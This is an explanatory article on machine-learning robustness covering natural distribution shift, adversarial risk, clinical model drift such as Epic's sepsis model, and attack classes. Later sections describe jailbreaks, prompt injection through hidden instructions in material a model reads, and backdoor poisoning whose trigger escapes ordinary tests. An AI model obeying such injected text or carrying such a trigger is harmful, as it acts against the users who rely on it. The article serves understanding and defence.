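# Robustness of machine learning systems to deliberate misuse and to natural distribution shift, and how stress testing improves defences

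## What robustness means, and how shift differs from attack

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system works as intended when its inputs or working conditions differ from those its developers built it on. A program that reads skin photographs well in one clinic but badly in the next is not robust. Neither is a spam filter that senders can get past by misspelling a few words, or a chatbot that a persistent user can talk into giving help its developers trained it to refuse. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues narrowed about 100,000 search results to 560 papers. They found the concept ill-defined in this literature but identified two main branches: robustness to natural changes in the data and robustness to deliberate attack. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) and *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) both note that researchers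 have mostly studied the two separately.

### What an ordinary test measures

To build a classifier, developers collect examples, each pairing an input $x$, such as a photograph, with the right answer $y$, such as "benign". They randomly split the examples into a larger training set and a smaller test set, which they hold back. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers $f(x)$ mostly agree with $y$ on the training set. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ scores how wrong each answer is. In its simplest form it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Developers want generalisation, meaning good answers on examples that were not used in training. They need a separate test set to measure it because a model could score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them.

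To get from a test score to a forecast, they need an assumption: that the training examples, the test examples and everything the model will meet later are independent draws from one probability distribution $P$. The distribution is an idealisation, a list of how likely each pairing of input and answer is to turn up. If the assumption holds, the average loss on the test set estimates the standard risk, the expected loss under $P$:

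$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good score on held-out data as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from $P$. An aggregate error rate of 2% may be spread evenly over all patients or fall almost entirely on one small group. The contract doesn't cover data from other distributions. Even this limited assurance is doubtful for large language models, which learn from text spanning nearly the whole internet. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a properly held-out test set no longer really exists for these models, because similar or identical passages recur throughout the training text and developers rarely publish what it contained.

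### Two other risks

Suppose the clinic buys a new camera. Nobody meant any harm, but the photographs now come from another distribution, $Q$, and the quantity that matters is the risk under shift:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The model and the loss stay the same; only the probability of each case changes. $Q$ can differ from $P$ in the inputs, in how often each outcome occurs, or in how the two are related. A low $R_P$ does not limit how high $R_Q$ can be. If the new camera mainly produces the kind of picture the model tends to get wrong, the error rate can rise from 2% to 50%. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that performance inside and outside the training distribution need not be correlated, and that a high score may be an accident.

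The third quantity brings in an adversary, a person or program that chooses inputs in order to cause a failure. Let $\Delta$ be the set of changes the adversary may make to an input. The adversarial risk is then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The formula averages the loss over ordinary examples after the adversary has made the most damaging permitted change $\delta$ to each. With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the share of ordinary inputs for which some permitted change leads to an error. In work on images, $\Delta$ commonly limits how much any pixel value may change, for instance to 8 steps on a scale of 255. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered in this way so that the model errs on it.

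Leaving the input alone is normally a permitted change, so adversarial risk is never lower than standard risk. Adversarial risk is also an upper bound on some risks under shift. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that robustness to the worst change in a set is a lower bound on robustness to every change in it, including random noise. If $Q$ arises from $P$ through changes that all belong to $\Delta$, then $R_Q \le R_{\text{adv}}$. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the set, and the usual sets are small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of sliding a picture sideways by one pixel. A person would hardly notice, but for most images this is a large change by the standard measures.

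Computing the maximum in the formula exactly for the usual pixel limits is NP-hard in general, and infeasible in practice for a large network. Testers therefore run a search algorithm, called an attack, and report the damage it finds. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the result a surrogate for the true risk, and warn that a model can come to do well on the surrogate alone. They showed that this had happened to several recently proposed defences by using a different type of search method to reduce their accuracy to near zero. A weak attack tends to underestimate adversarial risk however many examples the tester uses. This differs from the error in estimating standard risk from a small test set, which can go in either direction and shrinks with more examples.

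### Whether an attack is only another kind of shift

Adversarial attack can be treated as a form of distribution shift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) do this for language in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, where they treat adversarial examples as draws from a shifted distribution that surrounds the original one. This is mathematically valid. If $Q_f$ is the distribution produced by drawing from $P$ and applying to each draw the change that most damages the model $f$, then $R_{\text{adv}}(f) = R_{Q_f}(f)$, so adversarial risk is a risk under shift.

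As the subscript indicates, an adversary's input distribution $Q_f$ depends on the model $f$, while the distribution $Q$ under natural shift does not. The clinic's new camera takes the same pictures whichever model the clinic runs, so $Q$ stays fixed while the developers adapt to it. They can collect photographs from the camera, train a new model $g$ on them, and expect the improvement to last until conditions change again for some unrelated reason. Training $g$ on samples from $Q_f$ may well reduce $R_{Q_f}(g)$, but the adversary then searches again, this time against $g$, and produces inputs from $Q_g$.

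Gilmer and colleagues frame this as a question of who moves first. If an attacker must commit to a procedure without reference to the defender's model, that procedure defines a fixed distribution, and the defender has a significant advantage because they can collect samples from it and retrain. Once the procedure depends on the model's parameters, the defender no longer has a fixed distribution to learn. Gilmer and colleagues report that a number of published methods for detecting adversarial images failed for this reason, when other researchers redesigned the attack to take the detector into account.

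Failures are also found differently under shift and attack. Under shift, nobody chooses inputs because they cause errors, so errors occur at the rate $R_Q$, which a tester can estimate by sampling inputs and counting the errors. Under attack, someone searches for inputs that cause errors. The comparison of test methods by Li and colleagues reflects this difference. To study shift between domains, researchers take existing text from another source and apply the usual accuracy measures. To study attacks, they use a program that generates inputs from knowledge of the model, and they report how often it succeeded and how many queries it needed.

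Real cases can fall between attack and shift. Spammers who misspell telltale words are adversaries, but if they all use the same trick against every filter, the effect resembles a natural shift for a while. Gilmer and colleagues praise an early spam classifier built to withstand that trick, and add that years later there was still no perfect spam filter.

### A model that errs on 2% of inputs

If a classifier has a standard risk of 0.02, an ordinary user, whose inputs are drawn from $P$, meets an error about once in fifty uses. An adversary who can submit any input, and has found one on which the model fails, can cause an error every time by resubmitting it, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The standard risk is still 0.02, because it measures errors on inputs drawn from $P$, not on inputs the adversary chooses.

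An adversary may not need skill to find an error. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary alters nothing and either hopes that an ordinary input will be misclassified or keeps feeding in inputs until one is. At a 2% error rate, the chance of at least one error in $n$ independent tries is $1 - 0.98^n$, which passes 50% at 35 tries and 99% at 228. If developers cut the error rate a hundredfold, to 0.02%, ordinary users will notice the difference. But the adversary will still need only 5,000 tries on average, up from 50, and a script could make them in an afternoon if nothing limits the number of queries.

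A guided search finds errors even faster. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier with what was then the leading defence by drawing a line at a random angle across the image, and needed a median of 6 queries to produce an error. The defence's designers had built it to resist small changes to each pixel, but a line makes large changes to the pixels it covers. Some of the same researchers had earlier shown that, on one artificial high-dimensional dataset, an adversary could reliably find errors even when the model's error rate was below one in a hundred million. Nobody has proved as tight a link between error rate and vulnerability to attack for ordinary images.

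The adversarial risk of the 2% model depends on what the adversary may do. If $\Delta$ contains no changes, the risk is 2%. If the adversary may replace each input with any other that has the same correct answer, and the model makes at least one mistake in every class, the risk is 100%. Figures quoted for real systems fall between these extremes and mean little without a threat model, which is security researchers' term for a statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge, resources and permitted changes.

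How much weight to give each risk depends on how often an adversary is present. If an adversary is present a fraction $a$ of the time, the expected loss is $(1-a)R_P + aR_{\text{adv}}$. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison between an undefended image classifier and a defended one that made more errors on ordinary inputs. By this measure, the defended model was the better choice only if attackers of the specified type were present at least 7.1% of the time.

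### Making a model err and making it obey

In every case so far, the adversary wants a wrong answer. With language models, much of the concern is that a user will get correct help with something dangerous. Developers try to prevent this by training the model to refuse or by adding a safeguard, such as a classifier that blocks harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the help anyway. The restriction has failed even though the model has made no mistake about the subject, and the failure is worse when the answer is more accurate.

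*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes integrity violations from misuse enablement. In an integrity violation, the attacker forces a system to misperform against its intended objectives. In misuse enablement, the attacker gets round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. The attacker may be someone other than the user. In prompt injection, for example, someone may hide instructions in a web page that a model will read on a user's behalf, making the user the victim.

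This distinction changes the mathematics. An adversarial image has to stay close to a real one because the right answer depends on the input. As Rando and colleagues observe, replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. A harmful output, however, should never occur for any input. There is no starting example to stay close to, so there is no natural $\Delta$, and the average over $P$ is no longer a useful measure. The quantity to minimise is closer to $\max_x h(f(x))$, the worst harm $h$ that any input can produce. No one has a formal definition of $h$. Testers commonly ask another language model to judge, and many such set-ups count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless.

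Attackers also have more options with language models. Researchers never counted retraining an image classifier to ruin its accuracy as an attack worth studying, because it was trivial to do. But an attacker who retrains a language model to stop refusing can then use the knowledge it still has. Defenders can trivially prevent misuse by making the model refuse everything, so a measurement of resistance to misuse is of little use without a count of false refusals, the harmless requests that the model or its safeguard blocks.

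### Stress tests and their cycle

A stress test uses conditions deliberately chosen to be harder than those of the standard test set, or different from them. D'Amour and colleagues relate stress tests to their notion of a contract, which is an explicit statement of how the model should behave. The test uses specially designed inputs that could prove this statement false. When people or programs play the adversary, the stress test is called red teaming. Stress testing is a cycle of choosing conditions, measuring, diagnosing failures, repairing them, and testing again on fresh cases.

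To test for changed conditions, the tester might score each group of patients separately, use photographs from another camera, or alter one feature of an input and see whether the answer changes. To test for attacks, the tester must specify the threat model. European law requires attention to both. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" under one paragraph of the AI Act's Article 15 and protection against adversarial and poisoning attacks (poisoning is tampering with training data) under the next. The compliance-checking scheme in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) puts stress testing and the detection of data drift under reliability, and red teaming under robustness to attacks. The required level of robustness is less clear. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds the Act's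 definition of robustness and the related provisions insufficiently specified, which leaves much of the choice of conditions to whoever runs the test.

Attack success rates need a stated denominator, such as attempts or targets. An attack that succeeds on 2% of attempts will, by the arithmetic above, succeed against about 99% of targets if the adversary gets 228 independent attempts at each.

The right repair depends on why a model fails. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The ink did predict cancer in the training data, so the model with the lowest standard risk had to use it, and more data of the same kind would not have fixed the problem. Other failures arise because the training data fit several different models equally well. When D'Amour and colleagues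 retrained the same systems, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the resulting models had equivalent scores on the ordinary test but different scores on the stress tests. A developer can therefore retrain a model a few times to help identify the cause of a defect. If it appears in every copy, it probably comes from the data; if it appears in only some, that suggests extra requirements on the model could remove it. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) studies this kind of repair for a prostate cancer model, using clinicians' experience as the extra requirement.

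The retest needs fresh cases because a model trained on its own failures will probably pass those same cases, which shows little about the failures nobody found. To test for shift, the fresh cases can be new photographs from the same camera or, better, from a clinic that played no part in the repair. To test against an adversary, they have to come from a new search for attacks on the repaired model. Without that search, a defence can seem more robust than it is, as has happened with image classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three follow-up studies found less robust than first reported, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing such defences are quickly shown to be incorrect. For language models, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024)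 describes a perpetual cycle in which research on attacks and research on defences both strengthen the system.

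## How accuracy falls when conditions change

How much a natural shift hurts a model depends largely on which part of the distribution changes. The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$ splits into a product in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs $P(x)$ changes, but the right answer to any given input stays the same. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) mentions self-driving cars whose training data include too little night driving. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in the dark, so $P(y\mid x)$ doesn't change. The car does worse because its model never learned dark scenes properly and now has to process more of them. If the model errs on 1% of daytime pictures and 20% of night pictures, and one training picture in twenty shows night, its standard risk is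 about 2%. On a route that is half in darkness, its risk is 10.5%.

In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, $P(y)$, changes, but cases with the same outcome look as they did before. For example, a hospital sees far more influenza in January than in July, but influenza patients have much the same symptoms in both months.

In concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Adhikarla and colleagues give the example of stock-market prediction, where figures that used to precede a rise may precede a fall after a sudden change in the market. Even a model that had learned the right answer to every possible input, and so was safe from covariate shift, would be wrong after concept shift, and more data from the old period wouldn't help.

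Shifts also differ in pace and in whether they recur. A clinic that replaces its camera changes its images overnight, while other shifts are gradual. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated monthly, and the gap between them widens over time. Some shifts recur, such as those between seasons or between day and night. Retraining on recent data helps with a lasting change, whether sudden or gradual, but it can backfire with a recurring one, because a model retrained only on summer data may have to relearn winter every year.

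### The same test at a different prevalence

Label shift can make a diagnostic test much less useful even if the test itself doesn't change. Suppose a test flags 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who don't (its specificity). A specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease, uses the test first, and then a general practice, where 2% do, adopts it. The share of flagged patients who have the disease, called the positive predictive value, falls from about 69% in the clinic to about 16% in the general practice.

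| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 200 | 20 |
| With the disease and flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy | 800 | 980 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180/260 = 69% | 18/116 = 15.5% |

About two in three of the test's alarms are correct in the clinic, compared with fewer than one in six in the practice. Plain accuracy doesn't show this difference because it is 90% in both places.

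By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.9/0.1 = 9 in either place. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, a probability of 69%, and odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49, or 15.5%. Pure label shift is therefore fairly easy to repair, because someone who knows the new prevalence can correct the model's probabilities by rescaling the odds, without retraining the model.

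Some measures of performance change with prevalence and others don't, which can mislead readers. Medical studies most often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUROC compares one patient from each group, it doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. The PR-AUC changes with prevalence because it rewards a high positive predictive value. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports a PR-AUC of 0.881 over the first month of its test period and 0.777 over all twelve months. Part of that drop occurred because insurers denied a smaller share of claims, 33.0% over the twelve months compared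 with 44.8% in the first. The AUROC fell by only 0.035 over the same windows.

The same reasoning can show that label shift alone does not explain a fall in performance. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* describes a model that predicts which hospital infections will resist the available drugs. The share of resistant infections fell from 75.7% in 2020–23 to 37.6% in 2024, and the AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.586, which is close to chance. Label shift alone would not have changed the AUROC. Either resistant and treatable cases looked different in 2024, or the first AUROC overstated the model's performance. The 2024 AUROC is also a rough estimate, with a confidence interval from 0.468 to 0.695, because it is based on only 60 cases.

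### Shortcut learning

Accuracy can fall much further when a model has learned a shortcut, relying on something that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data. The skin-lesion network, for example, used surgical ink as a sign of cancer.

Suppose developers train a pneumonia detector on equal numbers of chest X-rays from two hospitals. The hospitals use different makes of machine, and each make leaves its own small mark in the corner of the X-ray. The first hospital takes the severe cases, and 90% of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 10% at the second. Guessing from the mark alone therefore gives the right answer 90% of the time. Looking for a cloudy patch in the lung, as a doctor would, gives the right answer only 80% of the time, because the patch can be faint and other conditions can cause similar ones.

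Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors, using any information that helps. If the two cues err independently, the mark is right and the patch wrong in 18% of all cases, while the patch is right and the mark wrong in 8%. The model with the fewest errors therefore uses only the mark. It scores 90% on a test set drawn at random from the same two hospitals, compared with 80% for a model that uses the lungs instead.

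A third hospital installs the detector. It has machines of both makes and sends each patient to whichever is free, so the mark is no longer related to pneumonia, and accuracy drops to 50%. A detector that relied on the cloudy patch would still have been 80% accurate. Formally this is concept shift, because the probability of pneumonia given the whole picture, including the mark, has changed, even though pneumonia looks the same in the lungs.

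*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector, studied by Zech and colleagues, that had learned features of particular hospitals unrelated to the disease. The detector had strong results on internal tests, but its performance differed widely between hospitals.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a deployed clinical model, Epic Systems' sepsis model, is harder to trace to a single cause. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic, a large American vendor of medical-record software, built the model to recalculate each patient's risk every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds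 of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. It performed much worse than the company had reported, with an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Many of these correct alerts added little, since only 183 were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics anyway.

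Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each measured accuracy. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition. The drop to 0.63 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of moving a model to a new hospital. The original model may also have relied on a shortcut, since its inputs included antibiotic orders, which predict a sepsis diagnosis only because a doctor already suspects it.

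Results from elsewhere are stronger evidence that location matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUROCs for the original model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* finds that real-world AUROCs for several Epic models also varied widely and were lower than Epic's own figures.

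In 2022 Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it over 227,091 encounters at four US health systems while the old model ran in the background. The new model did better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This comparison is cleaner than the one from 2021 because both models were tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis.

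Even after local tuning, results varied considerably between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Positive predictive values at the 60% setting ranged from 13% to 26%. The model did worst at the two large referral centres, where patients tended to be more complicated and to develop sepsis later in their stay. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

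### Models that age in place

A model can also decline without moving anywhere. To measure this, *Drift Happens* (2026) uses a forgetting curve. Let $M_{i,j}$ be the accuracy, in period $j$, of a model trained on data up to period $i$. The curve gives the average accuracy at a distance of $\ell$ periods from the end of training:

$$F(\ell)=\operatorname{mean}_i\, M_{i,\,i+\ell}$$

Averaging over many training dates keeps one unusually hard year from passing for an effect of age.

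In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) simulated six years of using a model that predicts, from what a nurse records on arrival, whether an emergency patient will need admission. They built the model from 133,814 visits to a hospital emergency department in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017, then ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. No hospital acted on the predictions. The model's AUROC, the usual measure of performance, averaged 0.875 over the six years, slightly above the 0.860 on the original data.

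The model's calibration had worsened, however. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of admission, about 30% are admitted, and likewise for other probabilities. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 0.012 to 0.047. Hospital managers would forecast demand for beds by adding up these probabilities, and the daily forecast was now off by 7.4 beds on average, up from 0.04. The starting figures are optimistic because they come from the two years of data used to build the model, but the later error is large enough to matter to a hospital. AUROC did not reveal the problem because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, which can be perfect even if every probability is too high.

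The model did worst in the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave of COVID-19. Williams and colleagues also retrained copies of the model every three or six months, which brought the average error down to between 4 and 4.5 beds. Each retraining used all the earlier data, so data reflecting a large recent change could still be only a small part of the training set.

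Kopanitsa studied four systems in clinical use at one large healthcare organisation, none of which had been retrained or given a new threshold. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any detectable change in how well they ranked patients. The declines were more closely correlated with changes in working practice, such as data that arrived late or not at all, than with changes in the patients. These correlations come from only four anonymised systems and can't establish the cause, but they suggest that a model's inputs can change even when a hospital's patients are much the same as the year before.

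Models trained on older data don't always perform much worse. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained a separate model on each year of admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. For predicting death, the model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, and the one trained on 2017 data had 0.878. The model trained on 2013 data had the highest, at 0.881.

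A slow decline is not always a good sign either. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares several ways of training clinical models on one health system's records and then using them at another, Duke. A model trained on a single year lost 11.5% of its initial performance at Duke within two years. A model designed for the worst case lost only 1.8% in eight years, but it had less performance to lose, as its worst-case AUROC of 0.731 was the lowest of those compared.

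### Changes in what people ask language models

People change how they write prompts as they get to know a chatbot. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a framework called LENS to test how much such changes affect a model's performance. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI's models from users who had agreed to share their data in return for free access. They grouped the English prompts by date, by type of user (early or late adopters, light or heavy users) and by region. From these groups they made 192 pairings of training prompts with test prompts from a later period, another user group or another region.

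Seegmiller and Preum then fine-tuned three open models, meaning they trained existing models further on a smaller set of examples. They used 27 sets of training prompts, which gave 81 models. The three original models had roughly 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and were much smaller than the OpenAI models whose answers they learned to imitate. For each pairing of training and test prompts, Seegmiller and Preum also trained a comparison model from the same base model, on the same amount of data, but with prompts from the same source as the test. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, judged which answer was better or whether they tied. The table gives the results for the models trained on mismatched prompts.

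| Kind of shift | Pairings | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as a "73% average loss", meaning the share of comparisons that a model lost to one trained on matching data, averaged over the three kinds of shift, not a 73% fall in accuracy. The figure doesn't measure how much better the winning answers were. Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose 42% of comparisons, so the 44% loss rate for shift over time is a small disadvantage, although it tended to grow as the gap between training and testing lengthened.

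The effects for user groups and regions are much larger, and somewhat puzzling. MAUVE measures how similar two collections of text are, with 1 the most similar. Prompts from different user groups scored 0.61 and prompts from different periods scored 0.54, so the user groups were slightly more alike, yet the loss rate was twice as high for user groups as for periods. Overlap in the training data may explain some of this. In the comparisons over time, the rival model was trained on every month up to the test month, including the months available to the model it was compared with, while different user groups and regions had separate data.

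Even so, a win rate of 1% or 2% is startling for models that share a base and differ only in 5,000 to 10,000 fine-tuning examples. The experiment is worth repeating with human judges, particularly as Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that using a language model as the judge has known limitations. The result bears most directly on a small model that a company has tuned for one set of customers, and is weak evidence about a much larger model trained on prompts from all kinds of users.

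### Why the decline goes unnoticed

When conditions change, a model usually keeps running and produces no error message. Detecting a fall in accuracy requires comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, which are known only later. A prediction of one-year survival, for example, takes a year to check. Kopanitsa found that delays in recording outcomes held up this kind of monitoring, while missing inputs and late data gave earlier signs of a problem.

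A model can also influence the outcomes used to judge it. When a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders count towards the standard criteria for sepsis, so the alert may be scored as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures for Epic's new model, although the rate of sepsis at the four sites stayed in line with earlier years.

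An average can also hide a large drop in accuracy for a small group. If the error rate for a group that makes up 5% of patients rises from 2% to 30%, and stays at 2% for everyone else, the overall rate rises only to 3.4%. A monthly check of 300 cases would then find about ten errors instead of six, but even at the old error rate, chance alone would produce ten or more in about one month in twelve. The study of insurance claims shows the same problem with real data. The PR-AUC was 0.677 for medical providers that were absent from the training data. This barely affected the overall figure of 0.777, because 95.4% of the claims came from providers that were in the training data. Splitting the results by group solves the problem only for groups that somebody thought to record. Adhikarla and colleagues point out that a dataset may contain subsets its makers never considered, such as different lighting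 conditions.

A model's confidence often stays high on inputs unlike its training data. A simple classifier computes a score $s(x)$ from the features of the input and converts it into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$. This formula doesn't account for how many training examples resembled $x$. An input unlike any of them can get a very high score because its features are extreme, and the classifier will then output a probability near 1 without any basis in the training data.

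*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model that was overconfident when tested on 152 later patients. Its AUROC was a respectable 0.88, and neither the inputs nor the frequency of thirst differed significantly from the development data. But its calibration slope was 0.58 instead of the ideal 1, so when the model put one patient's odds at ten times another's, the true ratio was nearer four. The passage of time may not be the cause, because a model that fitted its original data too closely can show the same pattern. A drift detector that monitored only the inputs would probably have missed the problem.

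A language model's answers can get worse in substance while their fluent wording hides the decline. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) examines AI agents that carry a memory from one session to the next. As an agent compresses and revises its memory, the memory can deteriorate, which makes the agent less reliable even if nobody changes the underlying model. The agent in effect shifts its own inputs, and its replies can remain well formed as this happens.

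## How an attacker finds and uses a model's errors

An attacker works to produce a particular failure, unlike the declines described so far, which nobody intended. The risk therefore depends on what the attacker wants and what they have to work with. A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Suppose an attacker's goal is to get a company's software to approve one forged invoice. They may know nothing about the model except whether it approved the last invoice they sent. Their only access is sending more invoices, and their budget runs out when the company becomes suspicious and closes their account.

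Attackers can have goals other than wrong answers and misuse. Vassilev and colleagues add attacks on availability, which stop other people from getting timely service, and attacks on privacy, which reveal something about the model or its training data. A privacy attack might show whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing, though they can often send queries and see the answers. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but testers often assume it to see how a system holds up in the worst case. Access determines which attacks are possible. Some attackers can change the training data, the model or its source code, while others can only send queries. Budget can also decide the outcome, though Vassilev and colleagues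 don't list it separately. A system that withstands ten queries may fail within ten thousand.

### Four classes of attack

| Class | Aim | Usual victim | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | A wrong answer | Whoever relies on the answer | The input, or part of it, when the model is in use |
| Jailbreak | Help that the model should refuse | People harmed by the misuse | Their own messages to the model |
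| Prompt injection | An action the user did not intend | The user | Some material the model will read |
| Poisoned training data | A lasting flaw in the model | Anyone who later uses the model | Some of the training examples |

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both work through text, but someone attempting a prompt injection may not have an account on the system. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can treat one as the other.

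Poisoning happens before the model is in use. In a backdoor attack, which is one form of poisoning, the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. A model with a backdoor can pass an ordinary test because the test set is unlikely to contain the trigger.

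### Why small changes add up

An altered input can look almost identical to the original. To see how such a small change can matter, take a linear model, which multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Let there be 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and let the attacker change each input by 0.01. If the inputs are pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, that is between two and three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change then adds 0.001 to the score, and together they add

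$$1{,}000\times 0.1\times 0.01 = 1.0$$

Now suppose that chance decides whether each input goes up or down. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, and they mostly cancel. Because the variances of independent changes add up, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of their number:

$$\sqrt{1{,}000}\times 0.1\times 0.01 \approx 0.03$$

The aligned changes have about 32 times the effect of the random ones, a ratio equal to the square root of 1,000. Random changes would match the attacker's only if all 1,000 signs were right by chance, which has a probability of about one in $10^{301}$. A tester who tried random noise of this size would conclude that the model was stable. But the attacker can move a score of −0.5 to +0.5, which raises the probability from 38% to 62% under the usual conversion and is enough to reverse the decision.

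The gap widens with the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, which makes the ratio nearly 390. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 inputs in which a linear classifier is at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to an attack. The attacker doesn't need full control of the input. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), if an attacker can move the input only within a randomly chosen set of $m$ directions out of $d$, the change they need grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$. With 1% of the directions available, they need a change ten times as large, which may still be hard to see.

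### Where adversarial examples come from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a search could find a barely visible change to an image that made a deep network misclassify it. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried. On handwritten digits, changes with an average size of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 were enough to make every answer wrong. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the network still got 51% of them right. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in small pockets that random sampling would almost never hit.

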